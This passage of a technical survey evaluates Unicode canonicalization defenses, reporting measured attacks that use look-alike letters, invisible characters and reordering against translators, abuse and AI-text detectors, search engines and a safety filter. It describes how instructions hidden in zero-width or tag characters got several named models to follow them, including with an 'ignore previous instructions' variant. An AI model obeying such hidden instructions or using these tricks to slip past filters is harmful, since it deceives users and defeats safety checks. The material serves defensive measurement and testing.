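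Tamil and Sinhala have their own scripts, so one program can handle both by checking the script of the letter before the joiner. This does not work for languages that share a script. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) describes normalizers for languages written in forms of the Arabic script. For Persian, Urdu and Sorani Kurdish, they replace Arabic yeh (U+064A) with Farsi yeh (U+06CC). For Uyghur, Sindhi and Malay, they do the reverse.

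Unicode normalization cannot resolve such cases because the right form depends on the language. Doctor and colleagues show six stored spellings of the Arabic word for "leader". Four look identical, and the other two have extra dots. NFC merges only one of the five variants with the correct spelling.

The guarantee for a group of canonicalizers depends on how the system picks one. If the operator or the user's settings fix the language, each canonicalizer's own guarantee holds. If a program detects the language from the text, an attacker may be able to influence the choice. For example, swapping the two kinds of yeh in a short Persian message might make the program identify it as Uyghur. The system would then apply the Uyghur rules and send the model a different canonical form.

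The system can prevent this by using two canonicalizers in succession. A strict one, c₀, merges all the variants that an attacker may use in any of the languages, and the detector L reads only its output. The system then applies the gentler canonicalizer for the detected language to the original text:

f(x) = g(c_ℓ(x)), where ℓ = L(c₀(x))

If a permitted edit turns x into z, then c₀(x) = c₀(z), so the detector chooses the same language for both. The canonicalizer for that language then gives both texts the same form if the edit is on its list. c₀ garbles the text, but this doesn't matter because the model never receives c₀'s output. The detector can still choose the wrong language, but it chooses the same one for every variant.

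### What researchers have measured

Few studies have measured how this kind of damage affects a model's answers. Most of the evidence is on related questions, such as how well models perform on altered text or how many tokens a tokenizer splits text into.

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on simple questions in English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. Some of the changes resemble what a canonicalizer does to legitimate text, such as replacing the Turkish ş with a plain s. All the models performed poorly on special Unicode formatting, such as letters in circles. The changes affected models with standard tokenizers substantially more than those with two unconventional ones, TokenMonster and ByT5, which uses single bytes. Tokenizer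 design mattered more than model size or length of training, so a larger model will not necessarily perform better on text that a canonicalizer has changed.

*A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024) tested two versions of ParsBERT, a Persian language model, on correcting spelling mistakes. The researchers then rescored the models after deleting the non-joiners from both their suggestions and the correct answers. Version 3.0, which can handle non-joiners, scored the same as before, while version 2.0, which cannot, improved by at least 3 to 4% on mistakes that produce another real word. Version 2.0 had evidently often suggested the right word without its non-joiner. Because the non-joiners were deleted during scoring, the result does not show how well a model understands Persian input without them.

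Normalization designed for a particular language seems to help. Doctor and colleagues trained simple statistical models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, with and without normalization, and tested how well they predicted further text. In models that predicted whole words, normalization reduced the prediction error (cross-entropy) by up to 3.5% for Malay and about 1% for Sindhi. The reduction was at most about 0.5% for the other languages, and the changes for Kashmiri, which had very little text, were not statistically significant. One of the Sindhi models that predicted single characters was slightly worse with normalization.

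The software changed 71% of lines in Malay but only 0.18% in Urdu, which partly explains the differences. The test text was identical in both conditions, so the experiment measured the benefit of cleaner training data, not the effect of changing a user's message.

*Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) found that script-specific normalization reduced tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, from 1.695 to 1.663 across 17 languages. That is a small gain in efficiency, and fertility does not measure whether a model understands the text.

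*Agaram 2.5B* provides the clearest measurement of damage. Its code, English and mathematics texts were first prepared with a step that collapsed runs of four or more spaces, and only 106 of 500 sampled Python files could still be parsed as valid programs. After the collection was rebuilt with its spaces intact, 452 could.

None of these studies tests a map from Cyrillic or Greek to Latin on ordinary Russian or Greek text. A defender who plans to use such a map would have to run that test.

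### Who bears the cost

A map that leaves ASCII unchanged doesn't alter an ordinary English message, but a Russian message loses some of its Cyrillic letters even when no one is attacking the system. A system can therefore pass every test in English and still serve other users badly. If the operator exempts Russian from the map, Russian users get better answers but less protection.

Many of these users already have worse tools. Di Cristofaro describes an "English bias" in text processing, which has left few reliable programs for other scripts. Altıntaş and colleagues found that noisy text harms models more in other languages than in English. Even the tokenizer in *MUTANT* (2025), which was made for Indian languages, split words into an average of 1.12 pieces in English after NFKC, compared with 2.30 in Malayalam and 3.72 in Santali.

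Overall accuracy can hide the damage. In another invented example, 1% of a service's messages are in Persian, and canonicalization lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 70%. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. To notice the problem, an operator would have to measure accuracy separately for each language, on ordinary messages as well as attacks.

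## Measured attacks on deployed systems, and measured defenses

A canonicalizer damages some legitimate messages, so it is worth using only if look-alike and invisible characters would do more damage without it. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues attacked eight text systems with a few edits that readers would not notice, and all eight performed worse. Later experiments measured similar attacks on language models, detectors of AI-written text and a safety filter, and several also measured how much canonicalization helps.

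### The 2021 attacks

The eight systems performed five tasks:

| Task | Systems | Texts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 |
| English–French translation | Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 20 each |
| Detecting abusive comments | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 |
| Detecting abusive comments | Google's Perspective | 50 |
| Textual entailment | Facebook's version of the model RoBERTa | 500 |
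| Finding and labeling names | A version of BERT | 500 |
| Recognizing emotions | A version of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 500 |

Textual entailment means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Each text received between zero and five edits. Each edit was an invisible character, a look-alike letter, a pair of neighboring characters stored in the wrong order, or an extra character followed by a backspace. The invisible characters were the zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner. The look-alikes came from intentional.txt, the shorter of Unicode's two look-alike lists.

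The attack program finds damaging edits by trial and error. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, submits each altered text and scores the system's output. For translation, the score is the number of single-character changes between the new translation and that of the unaltered text. The program then combines existing sets into new ones and replaces an old set with a new one if the new one scores at least as well. After at most ten rounds, it returns the best set. The search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence for translation and 18 seconds per abusive comment.

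In one example, Fairseq's translation of "And I think about my father" scored a perfect 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Inserting a zero-width joiner after the "a" in "about" lowered the score to 19.3. The new translation contained the French word "bout" ("end"), apparently because the model treated the last four letters of "about" as a separate word. With five invisible characters, the model mostly repeated "Et" ("and"), and the score was 0.9.

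Sentences altered to attack Google Translate also worked against Microsoft's service, and vice versa. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one system and use it on another. With only 20 sentences and at most three rounds of search per sentence, these two tests show that the services were vulnerable, but not precisely how vulnerable.

Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's abusive-comment detector by up to 75%. The insult quoted earlier, "You are a coward and a fool", got a toxicity score of 96.8% in its ordinary spelling and 8.2% with hidden backspaces.

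In other tests, the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rates with five edits. The last column gives the rate with no edits, because the model sometimes already gave the target answer.

| Task | Possible targets | Highest success rate | Without edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (100 sentence pairs) | 3 | 80.0% | about 33% |
| Names | 4 | 90.2% | not given |
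| Emotions | 6 | 79.2% | about 17% |

The figure for names is the least impressive of the three, because an attack counted as successful if the model gave the target label to even one piece of the text. The entailment attack hardly depended on seeing the model's probabilities, and still succeeded in up to 79.6% of cases when the attacker saw only the label the model chose.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight systems: IBM's detector, the name finder and the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues thought the tokenizers probably discarded these characters, although the models could also have learned to ignore them during training. A tokenizer that discards invisible characters already does part of what a canonicalizer does. But the experiment used only three such characters, so it does not show whether the same systems would ignore a soft hyphen or a variation selector.

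An attacker can also try to waste computing time. Boucher and colleagues ran the same search on Fairseq, scoring edits by running time, and the edits at least doubled translation time. Reorderings were the most effective, and each adds ten control characters for the model to process. A canonicalizer that resolves or rejects these characters removes this extra work before the model runs.

Boucher and colleagues also attacked the entailment model with five older programs that make visible changes, such as misspellings. Ten imperceptible edits did about as much harm as those programs.

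### Search engines and later attacks

A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none after Boucher and colleagues added 250 zero-width joiners to the phrase. They ran this test before reporting the problem, so the result describes Google's search engine as it was in 2021. In a follow-up study, *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues successfully attacked Google, Bing and an open-source search engine, and showed that an attacker could control the results for particular searches.

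Criminals had used invisible characters before researchers studied their effect on language software. *Fall of Giants* (2021), another study of zero-width characters and commercial text services, describes how attackers in late 2018 got messages past the security checks of Microsoft's Office 365 by putting such characters in the middle of malicious web addresses. The study counts 24 characters that an attacker can use this way, eight times as many as Boucher and colleagues tried.

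The attacks no longer take much skill because TextAttack, a public library for testing language models, includes all four kinds from the 2021 experiments as a ready-made program. Defenders can also run it against their own systems. In 2025, researchers found that character changes could get prompts past commercial filters meant to protect language models.

### Hidden instructions for language models

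The 2021 attacks confused models, while Graves tested whether invisible characters can give a language model instructions that its user cannot see. He asked five models 30 trivia questions. After the first word of each question, he hid an instruction to reply with a particular wrong word, so the answer showed whether the model had followed it.

Graves used two codes. One replaces each letter with eight zero-width characters, using one character for 0 and another for 1, so "Reply VIOLET" takes 96 characters. The other replaces each letter with one tag character. In half of the conditions, the models could write and run Python programs. Some prompts gave no hint, some named the code points that carried the hidden text, and some explained the whole code.

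Over 8,308 outputs, the share that contained only the hidden answer was:

| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Python makes such a difference because decoding is hard for a model without running code, but a program can do it in a few lines. Many of the answers in which the model complied included such a program.

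These averages overstate the danger to an ordinary user, because three of the four kinds of prompt told the model that hidden text was present. When the prompt gave no hint, the models obeyed the hidden text in at most 1.1% of cases without tools and in 0 to 11% with them. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page would therefore have failed most of the time. The higher rates matter when the attacker can also supply the hint, for example in the description of a tool that the model uses.

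Even an 11% success rate is high against a program that reads many pages. If a model read 20 pages with one attack on each, and each attack independently had that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time.

The models differed in which encoding they could read. With Python and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions hidden in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the instructions in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. A filter that removes only one type of character could therefore look effective with one company's model and fail with another's.

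Graves also tried more aggressive wording that told the model to ignore all its previous instructions. Opus and GPT-5.2 then followed the hidden instructions less often, but Sonnet's rate rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. All the hidden instructions were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would follow a harmful one. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, whose rates could be quite different.

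Graves recommends filtering but did not measure it. By the proof, a filter based on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point deletes every character of both of these codes, so the model receives only the visible question. Hints and Python then make no difference, because there is nothing left to decode.

The filter also has to clean any file that the model's Python programs can open. Otherwise a program can decode the hidden instruction and print it as ordinary English, which a canonicalizer would leave unchanged.

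### Reading the text from a picture

One defense needs no list of characters. The system draws the incoming text as an image, then uses optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into characters for the model. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the altered sentences they had made for Fairseq, 500 for each kind of attack. Their program first carried out the backspaces and reorderings, then drew the text in Unifont, a font they had tuned the OCR software to read.

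The OCR defense stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered translation scores on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misread ordinary text.

OCR is a canonicalizer too, so the proof applies to it:

c(x) = OCR(image of x)

If two texts produce the same image, and the software always reads a given image the same way, their canonical forms are equal. This explains the perfect results for three kinds of attack. The same reasoning covers look-alikes that no table lists, provided the font draws them with the same pixels as the letters they imitate.

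The guarantee does not hold when the pixels differ even slightly. The OCR software misread look-alikes more often than ordinary letters, so the defense weakened as sentences contained more of them. The test probably overstated the defense's strength somewhat, because the altered sentences came from a search against the unprotected model. A determined attacker would search for look-alikes that the OCR software misreads. That search would not help with invisible characters, which leave the image unchanged.

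For English text, a table that leaves ASCII unchanged is the better first choice, because OCR lowers accuracy for everyone and needs far more computation. OCR makes more sense when unlisted look-alikes are the main worry and an occasional misreading does little harm, for example as a second check on messages that a filter has already flagged as suspicious.

### Canonicalizing in training and in use

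A developer who trains a model can canonicalize the training texts, the texts users later submit, or both. Mady and colleagues compared these options for DeBERTa-ConPara, their detector of AI-written text. Its canonicalizer replaces look-alikes using a hand-picked table and removes accents, format characters and extra spaces.

The test used 672,000 texts from RAID, a collection that includes altered versions of both human and AI-written texts. The table shows the share of AI-written texts the detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of human texts.

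| Training texts | Texts in use | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Canonicalized | 96.57% | 96.98% |
| Canonicalized | Canonicalized | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Original | Original | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Canonicalized | Original | 79.48% | 95.28% |

The clearest result is in the last row, where a model trained only on cleaned text caught just 11.05% of the AI-written texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. If the training data is canonicalized, every text the model later checks must therefore be canonicalized too.

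The best result came from canonicalizing text only when the model was in use, not during training. Mady and colleagues attribute this to canonicalization's effect on the training data. RAID contains many versions of the same articles, and canonicalization turned three kinds of altered text (look-alikes, zero-width spaces and extra spaces) back into exact copies of the originals. Their software discarded the copies, which reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The model trained on canonicalized text therefore had less training data and no examples of these attacks.

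The cleaned data was also smaller, so that explanation does not separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of size. Training on canonicalized text with the copies left in, or replaced with new articles, would separate them.

The advantage over canonicalizing in both places is also small, at 2.05 percentage points. When Mady and colleagues trained one version of the detector three times with different random starting points, its score varied by 10.68 points. The table's four rows are more comparable than those three runs because they come from two models with the same starting point, but each model was trained only once. The same combination also did best in a second pair of models, which also used features such as readability. It beat canonicalizing in both places by 7.27 points there, which makes the result more believable but doesn't settle it.

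This result is consistent with the earlier advice to train on canonicalized text when the map changes the text heavily, because the canonicalizer in this experiment changes little in ordinary English.

For the model trained on original text, canonicalizing input at detection time raised detection from 85.78% to 96.98% for look-alikes and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces. Both final rates equal the rate for unaltered text, as they should if the canonicalizer restores the original. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise for the two attacks, from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but the low figures are for a model trained on canonicalized text and the high one is for the model trained on original text.

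Nearly all of the benefit came from these two attacks. Averaged over RAID's twelve categories of text, their gains of 11.20 and 23.18 points come to 2.87 points, close to the actual difference of 2.79 between the first and third rows. A canonicalizer can therefore look barely useful in an overall score even when it completely stops the attacks it was built for.

Canonicalization had little effect on detection in texts without character attacks. Applied while the detector was in use, it lowered detection on unaltered RAID texts from 97.17% to 96.98%. On two other English collections, it left the main measures unchanged to four decimal places. Mady and colleagues tested only English, so these figures don't show how removing accents would affect Spanish or Hindi.

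### False accusations

Most tests of AI-text detectors alter only the AI-written texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered the human texts as well, because honest writers' texts can also pick up invisible characters or odd spacing. They ran nine detectors on the RAID and DetectRL collections.

The difference is clearest in a detector that measures how well a language model predicts a text. The detector's quality score is the probability that it ranks an AI-written text as more suspicious than a human-written one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

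| Texts with zero-width characters | Quality score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.752 |
| AI-written texts only | 0.996 |
| AI-written and human texts | 0.576 |

In the middle row, the detector appears to do better under attack because it was reacting to the invisible characters. When human texts contained them too, it flagged 98% of those texts as AI-written, at a threshold that should have flagged 1%. A student who copied a paragraph containing these characters from a web page could be accused for that reason alone.

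More capable language models did not solve the problem. Shill and Nandi ran the detection method Fast-DetectGPT with two different language models. The version that did better on ordinary text flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents as machine-written, while the other flagged only 2%.

Canonicalization removed the problem for both human-written and AI-written texts. Shill and Nandi deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. The predictability detector's false accusation rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. The procedure restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the original text.

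They then replaced their short table with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that lead to ASCII characters. The longer list undid more of the substitutions, but it did not improve detection overall, and it did more damage to honest text:

| | 47 pairs | Unicode's full list |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of texts with look-alikes, compared with unaltered texts | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Unaltered RAID texts that the table changed | 3% | 15% |
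| Detectors that accused more human writers of unaltered texts | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Shill and Nandi blame entries that merge too much, such as those that turn a look-alike of capital I into a lowercase l. The same fault makes a skeleton hard to read, and here it did measurable harm even in English.

Extra spaces between words needed a separate step. With the short table alone, some detectors flagged none of the AI-written texts that had extra spaces. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space brought detection back to at least 90% of its normal level for all nine detectors, though one then wrongly flagged slightly more human-written texts.

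Canonicalization does not help against word substitutions because it leaves the new words unchanged. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, from 74% to 30%. An attacker whose look-alikes no longer work can switch to synonyms, although these take more effort and can slightly alter the meaning. Another limitation is that the short table was made for the attack in RAID. On DetectRL, where the look-alike attack also swaps words, detection recovered to only 16 to 91% of its normal level.

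### What a perfect score means

The most direct way to test a canonicalizer is to count how often an attack changes the model's answer. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) did this for a Polish safety filter that checks prompts for five kinds of harmful content. It altered 520 prompts in six ways and compared the filter's label for each altered prompt with its label for the original.

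| Attack | Labels changed, no defense | Labels changed, with canonicalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The canonicalizer reverses the first four kinds of edit. It doesn't restore missing accents, because that would require guessing, so the fifth row doesn't change.

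Only the look-alikes reach zero, because each Cyrillic or Greek letter in the table has one fixed replacement that lets the canonicalizer undo the swap with certainty. The other three repairs are useful but not guaranteed to work. Removing a repeated letter or a space inside a word, for example, requires guessing what the writer meant, and some guesses are wrong.

Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because their canonicalizer reverses edits they made themselves. They also trained the filter on texts with look-alikes, swapped digits and missing accents. That probably made the unprotected filter more resistant than most, so the 5.5% may understate the effect of look-alikes on a filter without such training.

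If a test uses only character swaps listed in the defender's table, the proof guarantees that a correct canonicalizer gets a perfect score, whatever the model and however many swaps there are. A lower score would mean the code has a bug. A perfect score confirms that the code follows the table, which is worth checking, but it doesn't show how the defense handles characters outside the table.

Shill and Nandi's short table lists the Greek look-alike for capital I but not the Cyrillic one, and the attack in RAID uses both. Because of this one missing character, only 31% of the texts matched the originals exactly after canonicalization, though the texts were almost identical to the originals by a measure of overlapping letter groups (0.988 out of 1).

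Those two figures differ because the canonicalizer restores a text only if its table covers every substitution in it. If the table covers a share q of an attacker's substitutions, and a text contains k of them chosen independently, the chance of restoring the whole text is qᵏ. With q = 0.99 and k = 50, that is about 61%, so nearly four in ten texts would still reach the model in altered form.

The leftovers did little harm here, since detection stayed at 86% or more of its normal level. But the RAID attack selects substitutions without regard to the defense. An attacker who knew the table would use the Cyrillic letter every time, making q zero. Averages over random attacks therefore give little indication of how well the defense would work against a deliberate one.

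A benchmark can also miss an error in the order of the steps. Mady and colleagues' canonicalizer applies its look-alike table before it splits letters from their accents, so it misses accented look-alikes such as Cyrillic ӓ unless the table lists them separately. Its perfect recovery on RAID doesn't reveal this error, because the benchmark's attack replaces plain letters.

A test can reveal gaps in the defender's table only if its look-alikes come from another source, such as real fraud messages or a search through fonts. Without such a source, the defender can remove some pairs from a copy of the table, run the system with that copy, and attack it with the removed pairs. The result estimates how much damage an unlisted look-alike would do to that model. If the damage is large, restricting the allowed characters or adding an OCR check may be justified.

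The defender should report the results for listed and unlisted characters separately, because a combined success rate depends mostly on how many of each the tester chose. If 900 swaps using listed characters never succeed and 100 using unlisted characters succeed half the time, the combined rate is 5%, but an attacker who uses only the unlisted characters succeeds half the time.
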